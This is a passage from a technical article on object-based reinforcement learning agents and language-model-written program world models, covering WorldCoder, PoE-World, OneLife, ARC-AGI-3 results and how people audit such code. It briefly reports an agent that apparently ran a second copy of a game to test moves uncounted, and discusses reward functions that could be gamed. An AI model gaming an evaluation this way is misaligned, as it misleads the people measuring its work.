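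These are some of the average scores before and after a change. The third column shows the scores of an agent that received the exact object list but processed it with an ordinary neural network.

| Change to the game | People | Pixels | Object list, network | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: enemy stops after returning the ball | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 19 → −20 | 16 → 17 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
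| Boxing: player coloured red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Frostbite: ice floes moved | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Bank Heist: two police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 | 720 → 108 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different level | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |

People often scored much lower than the agents in the ordinary games, but their scores rose in most of the modified ones. SCoBots lost about 20% of their score on average, less than the pixel agents. Colour changes had no effect on SCoBots, but SCoBots lost most of their score in Frostbite, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, where the modifications affected how the game plays. Ms. Pac-Man was hardly a fair test of shortcuts, because people's scores also fell by about a third. Delfosse and colleagues had also acknowledged in 2024 that their object lists do not cover mazes.

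The Pong results are the most informative. The network with the object list had the ball's exact position at every step, but it depended so heavily on the enemy that it went from winning by 19 points to losing by 20. SCoBots kept winning, probably because someone had already pruned the enemy. This suggests that a person's decision about what to leave out mattered more than the objects themselves. However, four other agents that received simplified images of the objects also kept winning, by 3 to 17 points. The form of the input evidently matters too, although the reason is unclear from the scores.

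In Kangaroo, the pixel agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0 in a modified version without dangers, as would be expected if it had learned to punch monkeys instead of climbing. People's scores rose from 460 to 2,431. The SCoBots in this study scored 0 in both versions, so the results do not independently test the earlier Kangaroo repair.

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, made a cleaner comparison by giving every agent exact information about the objects. The agents trained only on the game's own score still mostly fought threats in Kangaroo and shot enemies in Seaquest, although according to Seaquest's manual the player is supposed to rescue divers. They pursued the wrong goal despite having exact object information, because their reward had not changed.

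The researchers' own system, NEXUS, changes the reward. A language model reads the manual and writes a separate object-based reward for each of several skills, such as rescuing divers or surfacing for air. Each skill is a neural network trained on its own reward. In the most readable version, a few written rules choose the skill at every step. For example, the submarine surfaces if its oxygen is low or it has collected all the divers. These agents rescued more divers and got further in Kangaroo. When the researchers removed all threats, the versions with written rules generally held up better than the one in which a network chose the skill, probably because the rules stopped selecting skills that were no longer needed.

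People still have to check the language model's code and adjust its thresholds and priorities. Emunds and colleagues have not yet tested how well people understand the resulting agents. They also claim only that the choice of skill is readable, since networks produce the individual movements. A skill for rescuing divers could learn to follow another object that usually moves with the divers, as the Pong agent followed the enemy's paddle, and the written rules would look the same.

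## How does an agent write its world model as a program?

A SCoBot has a readable list of objects but no rules for how they change, so it cannot plan ahead. In a program world model, a language model writes those rules as code, which an ordinary computer runs.

### The loop, with a latched drawer

The agent starts by acting, often at random, and records each *transition*: the state before, the action, and the state after. Suppose the drawer robot receives its state as a list of drawers, with fields for how far out each one is and whether its latch is on. After a few pulls on the top and bottom drawers, a language model might read the record and propose this:

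```python
def transition(state, action):
    drawer = state.held            # the drawer whose handle is gripped, if any
    if action == "pull" and drawer:
        drawer.out += 2            # centimetres
    return state
```

The agent runs the code on every recorded transition and compares the prediction with what happened. The code does well until the robot tries the middle drawer:

| Drawer held | Latch | Before | Action | After | Predicted |
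|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottom | off | 0 cm | pull | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| bottom | off | 2 cm | pull | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| top | off | 3 cm | pull | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| middle | on | 0 cm | pull | 0 cm | **2 cm** |

The agent sends the last row back to the language model, along with the code, and asks for a repair. The language model changes one line:

```python
    if action == "pull" and drawer and not drawer.latched:
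```

The program now reproduces all four transitions. A rule that the middle drawer never moves would also reproduce them, so the match shows only that the program fits what has already happened. The planner then uses the program to search for actions that reach the goal, and the robot carries them out. If an outcome differs from the program's prediction, it goes back to the language model as a new mismatch.

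Planning with a program that the language model has written can work much better than asking the model what to do. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote programs for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four from the rules and some sample play, and revised them until their predictions were fully accurate. A standard search through the Connect Four program won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing its own moves.

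### WorldCoder and the optimism condition

The repaired drawer program contains no action that releases a latch, so the planner can't find a way to open the middle drawer. The robot could try random actions until one worked, but *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) presents a faster way to explore.

Their agent writes two Python functions. The transition function $\hat T$ predicts the next state. The reward function $\hat R_c$, for a goal $c$ stated in ordinary language, returns a reward and whether the agent has reached the goal. Both functions must fit the record $\mathcal D$:

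$$\hat T(s,a)=s' \;\text{ and }\; \hat R_c(s,a,s')=(r,d) \quad \text{for every } (s,a,r,s',c,d)\in\mathcal D$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent actually received and $d$ records whether the episode ended at the goal. The functions must also meet an *optimism condition*, which requires that some sequence of actions lead to the goal inside the program:

$$\exists\, a_1,\dots,a_\ell:\;\; s_i=\hat T(s_{i-1},a_i)\text{ for each } i, \;\text{ and }\; \hat R_c(s_{\ell-1},a_\ell,s_\ell)=(r,\text{true}) \text{ with } r>0$$

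The drawer program fails this condition, as would the rule that the middle drawer never moves. The language model therefore has to guess at a mechanism that nobody has observed, such as a button on the handle:

```python
    if action == "press" and drawer:
        drawer.latched = False
```

The planner can now choose one press and three pulls, which moves the drawer out 6 cm, past the 5 cm that counts as open. If pressing does nothing on the real cabinet, the robot has a new transition that contradicts the program, and the language model generates another guess.

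Tang and colleagues prove that such an agent reaches its goal within $L(K+1)$ actions. $L$ is the greatest distance between any two states, counted in actions along the shortest route. $K$ is the size of the largest set of transitions in which each one contradicts some program that fits all the others. The bound holds because every plan either succeeds or produces a contradiction within $L$ steps, and there can be at most $K$ contradictions. With $L=10$ and $K=5$, the limit is 60 actions. The proof makes strong assumptions: a deterministic world, a perfect planner, and a language model that always finds a program meeting both conditions.

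In one grid-world task, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box. WorldCoder learned a correct program within 100 actions. It failed without the optimism condition, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no world model, failed even after 300 million actions. GPT-4, which wrote WorldCoder's programs, had prior knowledge of what keys are for, so the comparison with PPO is hardly equal. But such knowledge was not enough by itself. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a language model that chose its own moves solved only 15% of basic levels, while WorldCoder built a usable program from 50 actions for about $15. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) presents a newer agent, TheoryCoder-2, which also learns reusable abstractions and needs considerably less experience than WorldCoder.

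In the key-and-door task, the code at first covered only turning left and right. The language model then guessed that the agent could walk through anything except a wall, but this failed when the agent walked into the locked door. Next it guessed that the agent picks up a key by standing on it, and this also failed.

The reward function was also a guess. Its first version gave a reward of 1 for each move closer to the box and −0.01 for a move away, so an agent could have accumulated reward by pacing back and forth. The language model soon replaced it with a function that gives a reward only when the agent is carrying the box. If it hadn't, the first step towards the box would have revealed the error, because the game gave no reward for that step.

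That protection depends on the game giving real rewards. The optimism condition requires only that some reward be within reach, so a language model can satisfy it by making the goal easier. Tang and colleagues treat this as an advantage because, before the agent has earned any reward, the program might reward touching the key, which is a useful first step. But with a real cabinet and no outside source of reward, the program might reward pressing the latch, and nothing in the record would ever contradict it. The condition did help with new instructions, where simply asking GPT-4 to write a reward function worked poorly.

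### PoE-World and the product of rules

Finding one program that explains everything gets harder as the number of rules grows. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders and jumps over skulls to reach a key. WorldCoder's program for the game had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) instead used a language model to write hundreds of small programs. Each encodes one rule, such as that a player who stands on a conveyor belt and does nothing drifts one pixel to the left.

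The language model writes each rule as ordinary code with a definite answer, and PoE-World turns that answer into a probability distribution. The value that the code sets gets most of the probability and every other value gets a little. If the rule does not apply, all values are equally likely. PoE-World then multiplies the distributions:

$$p(v)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(v)^{\theta_i}$$

$v$ is a possible value of one property of one object, $p_i(v)$ is the probability that rule $i$ assigns to $v$, $\theta_i$ is the rule's weight, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

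Suppose rule A states that a pull moves the held drawer 2 cm, and rule B states that a latched drawer stays where it is. The robot pulls on a latched drawer, and the possible movements are 0, 1, 2 and 3 cm:

| Movement | Rule A | Rule B | Combined, both weights 1 | Combined, rule B's weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.03 | 0.91 | 48.4% | 96.6% |
| 1 cm | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 2 cm | 0.91 | 0.03 | 48.4% | 3.2% |
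| 3 cm | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.6% | 0.1% |

With equal weights, the two rules make 0 and 2 cm equally likely. If rule B has a weight of 2, the product is 0.03 × 0.91² ≈ 0.0248 for 0 cm and 0.91 × 0.03² ≈ 0.0008 for 2 cm, so the model almost always predicts 0 cm. When the latch is off, rule B gives every movement a probability of 0.25. This multiplies all four products by the same factor, so rule A's 91% for 2 cm is unchanged.

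PoE-World chooses the rule weights that make the recorded transitions most probable, with a small penalty for large weights, and deletes any rule whose weight falls below 0.01. This removes bad rules without anyone having to debug them. WorldCoder had no such mechanism, and its program for Montezuma's Revenge included bullets that do not exist in the game.

PoE-World learned from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps of play. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also tested it on rearranged versions of both games, without new demonstrations:

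| Agent | Pong | Pong, three balls and enemies | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder's model, same planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World still lost badly at Pong, though PPO needed more than a million steps to overtake it. Its score of 100 in Montezuma's Revenge means it reached the key, which PPO never did. It was unreliable because only five of nine planning attempts succeeded.

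PoE-World also learned hard constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet are not level with the top of the conveyor belt. Without these constraints, only two of nine attempts succeeded, although the model still predicted 30% of test frames exactly, compared with 31% with them. A few impossible predictions can make a long plan fail while hardly affecting average accuracy.

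### OneLife and a world with chance in it

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, a system that learns without a demonstration or a goal. It learns from a single episode of a survival game in which the player gathers wood and stone, crafts tools, and meets zombies that move partly at random. A language model plays the episode and is instructed to discover as many of the game's mechanics as it can.

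OneLife then compares each state with the next. For every property that changed, it prompts a language model to write a *law*, a small program with a precondition and an effect. One law for mining adds one to the player's stone count if the player acts on a stone tile and has a pickaxe. A law can easily leave out a condition that happened to hold when the change occurred. For example, the law for crafting a stone pickaxe checks for wood and stone but not for the crafting table that the game also requires.

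Laws can also disagree. One law moves skeletons at random and another keeps them still. OneLife combines their predictions with weights, as PoE-World does, but includes only the laws that currently apply to the property in question:

$$p(v\mid s,a)\;\propto\prod_{i\in I(s,a)} p_i(v\mid s,a)^{\theta_i}$$

$I(s,a)$ is the set of those laws, and a transition affects only their weights. Khan and colleagues argue that PoE-World's inactive rules add noise. However, an exactly uniform prediction cancels out of PoE-World's formula, as rule B's did with the latch off, so it is unclear how much of OneLife's advantage comes from this change.

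A test of this advantage required each model to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, where all the others broke a rule of the game. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a baseline that used PoE-World's way of fitting weights and 8.5% for a random model. WorldCoder never ranked it first, probably because a deterministic program cannot represent chance. OneLife also ranked the true state higher on average than the PoE-World baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios. That baseline used OneLife's exploration and laws, so this comparison tests only how the weights are fitted.

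OneLife therefore ranked the true state first less than one time in five. It still identified the better of two plans in all three planning tests. In one test, the player could fight two zombies immediately or craft a sword first. Crafting the sword first doubled the reward in the real game, from 1.0 to 2.0. OneLife predicted 1.67 without the sword and 2.03 with it. Guessing would get all three comparisons right one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the model is good enough for planning.

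### What people supplied

| System | State it received | Other help | Where the goal sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | Exact objects and properties | A goal in ordinary language | A reward function the agent wrote, corrected by the game's rewards |
| PoE-World | Objects read from the game's memory | A demonstration, a test for contact between objects, and prompts for different kinds of rule | An object that people chose for the player to touch |
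| OneLife | The game's complete internal state | General hints about survival games | Nowhere during learning; people wrote reward functions for the planning tests |

These systems did not have to solve the harder problem of finding objects in images. Even to read objects from the game's memory, Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair OCAtari, the tool that supplied the SCoBots' objects, by hand for each game. On a robot, a detector would have to supply the state, and the synthesis loop would treat the detector's errors as facts. If a shadow made a shut drawer look open, the agent would report a mismatch, and the language model might well write a rule to explain it.

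In PoE-World and OneLife, people choose the goal and can change it without the agent having to relearn how the world works. WorldCoder can also keep its transition function when the goal changes, but a language model has to translate the new instruction into a reward function, and people have to read that function to know what the agent is pursuing.

### Writing the program from a description

A language model can write the program from a description of the environment, before the agent has any experience. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among several copies of one language model. One copy searches the web for details missing from the description, and another writes the code. A third writes small automatic checks for the code, and a fourth tests it by trying to carry out tasks in the simulated environment. The copy that wrote the code then revises it based on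 the test reports.

Hu and colleagues tested Agent2World on 18 control tasks from *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), the paper that introduced an earlier method, GIF-MCTS. On tasks with a fixed set of actions, both methods predicted about equally well, with accuracies of 0.917 and 0.914. But planning with Agent2World's programs scored 0.83, compared with 0.68 for GIF-MCTS, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is planning with the true environment. As with PoE-World's constraints, there was a large difference in usefulness despite nearly equal accuracy. On tasks with continuous actions, Agent2World's accuracy was only 0.36 and its planning score 0.31.

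In another benchmark, the system wrote text games from descriptions. About 90% of the games ran properly, but only 15% could be won. WorldCoder's optimism condition targets this fault by rejecting programs in which the goal is unreachable. Revision mostly removed superficial errors, such as functions with the wrong number of inputs, and the remaining errors were increasingly about how the world behaves. The developer and the testers also use the same language model and description, so if the model misreads the description, the tests may contain the same mistake.

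### Do the strongest agents still need a program?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract games without instructions, in which an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), a coding agent wrote Python functions for the rules, for recognizing a completed level and for planning. It checked that they reproduced the recorded frames and repeatedly simplified them. A helper program carried out the plans and stopped as soon as the game differed from the prediction. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games. The agent's goal is its own hypothesis about what completes a level, which it can correct when a level fails to end as predicted. In an older version of the test setup, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves without those moves counting, which gave it a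 perfect world model without having to write one.

A follow-up paper, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), compared this approach with simpler ones. One version of the agent kept only written notes about the game, though it could still run short scripts. With GPT-5.5, this version did better than one that had to maintain a program but was not told to simplify it or check it against the record. The version that had to maintain, simplify and check a program scored highest in every setting, sometimes narrowly, and used far more resources.

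With the newer GPT-5.6-sol at maximum effort, the agent with written notes completed every level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The fully checked version used less than half as many actions as the baseline, and it also completed every level at a lower effort setting. The games were public before this model came out, so they may have been in its training data. Still, a strong agent can now win these games without maintaining a program, so the case for requiring one depends increasingly on whether people can read and check it.

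## Can a person audit a world model written as code?

Papers on program world models tend to call them interpretable, editable and verifiable, which are three different properties. A model is interpretable if a reader can predict what it will compute, editable if someone can correct one rule without breaking the others, and verifiable if there is a check that would expose its mistakes. Researchers have measured editing and verification mostly with language models doing the work, and they have hardly measured how well a reader can predict what a model will compute.

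### Reading

Studies in which people read a world model written as code and used it to make predictions are hard to find. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a typical example, presents OCM, an agent that records what it learns about text-based environments as Python classes. After the agent made pink glazed terracotta in a crafting game, it wrote one class with the exact recipe for the intermediate ingredient and another noting that this ingredient has to be smelted. The paper describes the code as auditable because it is ordinary source code, but also states that the work involved no user studies.

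In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people on formulas instead of programs. The formulas were in signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that can also express quantities and time limits. Each of 62 participants judged 30 cases from a grid-based game of capture the flag. Each case had a starting position and a formula that limited which plans the blue team could choose. The participant had to decide whether every permitted plan would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy the formula. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the formulas guaranteed a win, so someone who approved every formula would have scored about 50%.

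Participants were also usually right about formulas that guaranteed a win but usually wrong about formulas that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake. They were almost equally confident when right and when wrong. Translating the formula into indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (a rank correlation of 0.28). Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, none of which had tested this on anyone but its authors.

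The 45% figure is a poor estimate of how well an engineer would audit Python, because a reader can run a program, but not a formula, on an example, and because 49 of the 62 participants were not familiar with formal methods. But someone auditing Python still has to answer the same kind of question, whether anything the rules permit could go wrong, and that is harder than working out what each line means.

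The closest thing to a human audit of a world model dates from 2023. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for planning problems. A PDDL model lists the preconditions and effects of each action. For the drawer, it might contain this:

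```
(:action pull-open
  :parameters (?d - drawer)
  :precondition (and (handle-gripped ?d) (not (latched ?d)))
  :effect (open ?d))
```

Graduate students who knew PDDL reviewed GPT-4's models and marked 59 errors:

| Domain | Actions | Parameters and conditions in the corrected model | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 22 | 271 | 53 |
| Parcel logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 |
| Changing tyres | 13 | 108 | 4 |

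The household model had about one error for every five terms, while the logistics and tyre-changing models had one for every 27. Logistics and tyre-changing are old competition problems that were probably in GPT-4's training data, so the household figure is probably the better guide to a new environment. Three of the 59 errors were in syntax, which an automatic validator can catch. The other 56 were factual. For example, the action for picking up an object did not account for something else being stacked on top of it.

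Trained people can evidently find many errors by reading. We don't know how many errors the students missed, because their own corrections were the standard of correctness. Measuring this would require having people check models with errors planted in advance.

The validator cannot replace such readers. *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small trial in which graduate students prompted an AI system to write PDDL for a robot. The result passed basic validation but often lacked proper preconditions. Language models were also unreliable checkers. In *Text2World* (2025), one judged whether PDDL models contained errors of meaning and was right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. That figure is probably out of date because models have improved so much since.

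### Editing

The students in Guan and colleagues' study described each factual error in ordinary English, such as "there is a missing effect: the item is no longer pickupable after being mashed", and GPT-4 corrected the code. Fixing all 56 errors took 59 messages. The three extra messages were needed because the user repeated one error and GPT-4 introduced new ones, which took two messages to fix.

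Using the world models that people had corrected, a standard planner found valid plans for 95% of household tasks and all the logistics tasks. GPT-4 planning by itself solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the logistics tasks. The planner's remaining failures all came from GPT-4's translation of the user's instruction into a formal goal.

In more recent studies, machines do the editing. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) change a game after an agent has modelled it, by altering how an object behaves, adding new objects or replacing a global rule. They then count how many lines and functions a language model has to change to repair the agent's program, and test the repaired program on unseen transitions. They report that programs organized by object type, where the evidence supports that organization, are easier to repair than one long function. Short, local changes should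 also leave a human reviewer less to reread, but the number of changed lines doesn't show whether the reviewer would notice a bad change.

Automatic repair is also unreliable. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tested language models on faulty PDDL, giving them test plans that should work and others that should fail. The best model reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.87, compared with 0.49 for an older method without a language model. Yet its repaired PDDL passed only 82% of the tests on average, and only 6% in one domain.

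An edit to a world model's code can look right but make its predictions worse elsewhere. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes the rules of an unfamiliar game as a program. In a version without a check against past play, the agent revised its rule for identifying the active piece. Its predictions improved on the current level, but the share of its recorded history that the program could reproduce fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Someone who reviewed only the changed lines might well have approved them. *PatchWorld* (2026) shows the language model up to 16 failed predictions and, to guard against such damage, accepts its repair only if the new program does better on a wider record.

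### What replaying the past can establish

*Replay verification* means checking a program against the agent's recorded transitions. Zeng and colleagues define a program $P$ as consistent with the history $\mathcal H_t$ when the set of mismatches is empty:

$$\{\, i<t : \hat o^{P}_{i+1} \not\simeq o_{i+1} \,\} = \varnothing$$

Here $o_{i+1}$ is the observation that followed action $i$ and $\hat o^{P}_{i+1}$ is the program's prediction of it. If the set is empty, the program's predictions match the past observations, but many other programs may match them equally well.

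The drawer robot's four recorded pulls are an example. In the last, it pulled the latched middle drawer while the top drawer was 5 cm out, and the middle drawer did not move. The obvious explanation is the latch. But many filing cabinets have an interlock that holds the other drawers shut while one is open, and an interlock explains the same record:

```python
# Program A: a latch holds its drawer
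if action == "pull" and drawer and not drawer.latched:
    drawer.out += 2

# Program B: an open drawer locks the others
if action == "pull" and drawer and not any(d.out >= 5 for d in others):
    drawer.out += 2
```

| Drawer pulled | Its latch | Other drawers | Observed | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottom, at 0 cm | off | top 3 cm, middle 0 cm | 2 cm | 2 cm | 2 cm |
| bottom, at 2 cm | off | top 3 cm, middle 0 cm | 4 cm | 4 cm | 4 cm |
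| top, at 3 cm | off | middle 0 cm, bottom 4 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| middle, at 0 cm | on | top 5 cm, bottom 4 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| middle, at 0 cm | off | top 5 cm, bottom 4 cm | not tried | **2 cm** | **0 cm** |
| middle, at 0 cm | on | both shut | not tried | **0 cm** | **2 cm** |

Both programs pass the replay check, but they lead to different plans. With program A, the planner looks for a way to release the latch, while with program B it pushes the top drawer shut. If the cabinet has both a latch and an interlock, both plans fail.

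Reading the code helps someone who has used a filing cabinet think of the alternative, though it doesn't show which program is true. Comparing the two conditions then shows which experiment would distinguish the programs: releasing the latch, leaving the top drawer open, and pulling. Someone could also compare two opaque models by running them on thousands of states, but would have less idea where to look.

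The four pulls give even less evidence about the goal. None of them achieved it, so the goal could be "the middle drawer is open", "all three drawers are open" or a condition that can never be true. Courtis and colleagues include rewards in their replay check, so it catches a goal condition that wrongly predicts success in a recorded state. But the record contains no positive example until the agent succeeds. Outside games, there is often no signal of success unless a person or a success classifier supplies one.

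Passing a replay check does not put a statistical bound on a program's error rate, even when the record is long. If a program correctly predicts $n$ randomly chosen transitions in an independent test, its error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which is 1.2% for 252 transitions. This calculation does not apply to a replay check because the language model has revised the program until it passed, and because a planner may seek out states unlike those in the record.

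In one of Zeng and colleagues' games, the player has limited energy and can refuel at stations that work only once. A record with one visit to each station is also consistent with a rule that stations are reusable. An agent that relied on this rule went back to a spent station and ran out of energy, 42 actions after its first wrong prediction. The full system compares each prediction with the outcome as it plays and drops the rest of the plan at the first mismatch, which limits the damage to about one action. One wrong action does little harm in a game, but it could break a glass in front of the drawer.

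Code described as "verified" may not even have been checked against past observations. OCM checks only that the code runs without errors, so a recipe with the wrong ingredient would pass. The check is still useful, since removing it lowered the agent's success rate in the crafting game from 49.6% to 39.3%.

Rodionov uses a much stricter check. It replays every attempt from the first level onward and requires each predicted image, once any animation has settled, to match the recorded one in all 4,096 cells. However, the agent can override visual details it cannot yet explain and still pass. Each override produces a warning, and the instructions describe it as modelling debt. An auditor should read those warnings before trusting a pass.

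### ARC-AGI-3 and the value of a program

Rodionov's check was part of the experiment on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions that is close to an ideal setting for program world models. Each game appears as a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours, and the agent has up to seven actions. In one game, the agent has to work out that it should change a symbol it carries to match a target and reach the target before its energy runs out. The 25 public games have six to ten levels each, and later levels can add new mechanisms.

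The score, *relative human action efficiency*, compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. People can solve all the games. The best verified score by a frontier model was 0.51% when the benchmark launched in March 2026, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

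Rodionov's first system, from May 2026, scored 58.1% on the public games with GPT-5.5 and 41.3% with GPT-5.4. To find out which of its parts had helped, Rodionov compared four versions of a simpler agent in July:

- The first keeps written notes on how the game works.
- The second must also maintain a program and planning code.
- The third also receives regular prompts to replace special cases in its program with general rules.
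- The fourth adds a fixed format for the program and tools for replaying the record.

All four could write and run short scripts. Each played every public game once per setting, with these average scores:

| Model and reasoning effort | Notes | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
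| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

The last two rows come from a follow-up that used updated software, so they can be compared with each other but not strictly with the rows above.

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four main settings. Simplification usually helped, except with the weakest combination of model and effort, where repeated rewriting may have disrupted a world model the agent had barely formed. In the main study, the version with replay checks used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the version with notes. The replay version's consistent lead may not come from replay alone, because it also received templates and other tools.

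Some of the margins between versions are too small to trust. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the checked version scored 4.8 on one game where the version with notes scored 90.6. That game alone lowered the checked version's average by 3.4 points, which is more than its lead over either the version with notes or the simplified version. The choice of model and effort affected scores more consistently than the choice of version.

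Zeng and colleagues found a larger benefit from programs. With Claude Opus 4.8, their system scored 72.9% on the ten games that take people the most actions when it wrote its model of the game as a program, and 58.8% when it wrote the model in prose. On one level, the prose version kept reconsidering how pieces connect and needed 1,219 actions, while the program version searched through possible arrangements and needed 279.

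The two results are compatible. Zeng and colleagues' system uses the program to search for plans and tests the program's predictions at every step, and removing either feature lowered the score below 60%. In Rodionov's study, an agent that had to write a program but had no such tools often did worse than one with notes. Code seems to improve play mainly when other software runs it and checks its predictions against the evidence.

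The strongest recent models can do well on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark without being required to write a program. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could retain its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games outside the public set when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders cannot read. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached 100% with a special setup.

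GPT-6 Astra built a structured model unprompted. According to ARC Prize, it turned the games into logical rules and invented a compact shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. But a notation that a model invents for its own use can be highly structured and still be unreadable to anyone else.

Length is an obstacle if programs are worth requiring mainly because people can check them. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, Zeng and colleagues' agent had written 2,012 lines of code after about 20,000 actions, while a version that used prose had 6,133 lines of notes. The code has a third as many lines, but it would still fill about 40 printed pages, and participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment struggled with formulas of fewer than 50 symbols.

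## Does a legible world model make the agent's decisions legible?

Suppose a person has read the whole program that Zeng and colleagues' agent wrote for its maze, and has correctly concluded that every line is right. They can now work out what any action would do. They may still have no idea which action the agent will take next, because the model is only one of four things that produce a decision:

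| | Drawer robot | Chess program |
|---|---|---|
| *Model*: what each action leads to | A pull moves an unlatched drawer 2 cm | The rules of chess |
| *Objective*: what the agent is set to achieve | open(middle drawer) | Checkmate |
| *Search*: how the agent compares possible actions | Tries out sequences of presses and pulls | Looks ahead through moves and replies |
| *Policy*: which action it picks in each state | Press the latch, then pull | A move for every position |

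Knowing the drawer robot's model and objective is almost enough to understand its decisions. If it has six possible actions, there are only 1,296 four-step plans, and a person can quickly dismiss most of them.

### Chess, where everyone knows the rules and the goal

The rules of chess fit on a few pages and every player knows the objective, so the model and the objective are both fully legible. But a typical position offers about 35 legal moves. Looking ahead six half-moves, three by each side, gives

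$$35^6 \approx 1.8 \text{ billion}$$

lines of play. Someone who examined one line per second without a break would need 58 years. Programs skip most of these lines. A standard method called alpha-beta pruning abandons a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already examined. In the best case, this method can prove which move is best at that depth from $2 \times 35^3 - 1$ lines, or about 86,000. Checking that proof by hand would still take a full day at one line per second, and strong programs look much further ahead than six half-moves.

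The search nearly always stops before checkmate, so the program also needs an estimate of who is winning. In strong programs, this estimate comes from a neural network. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, uses a network to suggest promising moves and to estimate the result, and its search relies on both. Its objective is to win, but it chooses moves mostly by comparing these estimates. A person who asks why AlphaZero gave up a pawn can follow the line its search predicted and check that every move is legal. But the line may end in a quiet position that the network scores slightly higher than some other quiet position, and the rules of chess don't explain that score.

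People can recover some of what such a network has learned. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines its search selected from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then did better on new puzzles. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than practice, but the result suggests that people can learn a concept from a network even if nobody has a name for it. However, a grandmaster who has learned a few of AlphaZero's concepts is far from being able to predict its next move.

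### Asking why the agent chose this plan and not another

A legible model lets people question a decision by checking what the agent predicts after each step or by running their own plan through the same model. Suppose a robot that opens drawers has a world model written as a program, which includes the rule that one open drawer locks the others. The top drawer is open, and the robot closes it before pulling the middle one. An onlooker who expected it to pull the middle drawer immediately can test that plan in the program, which predicts that the middle drawer will not move.

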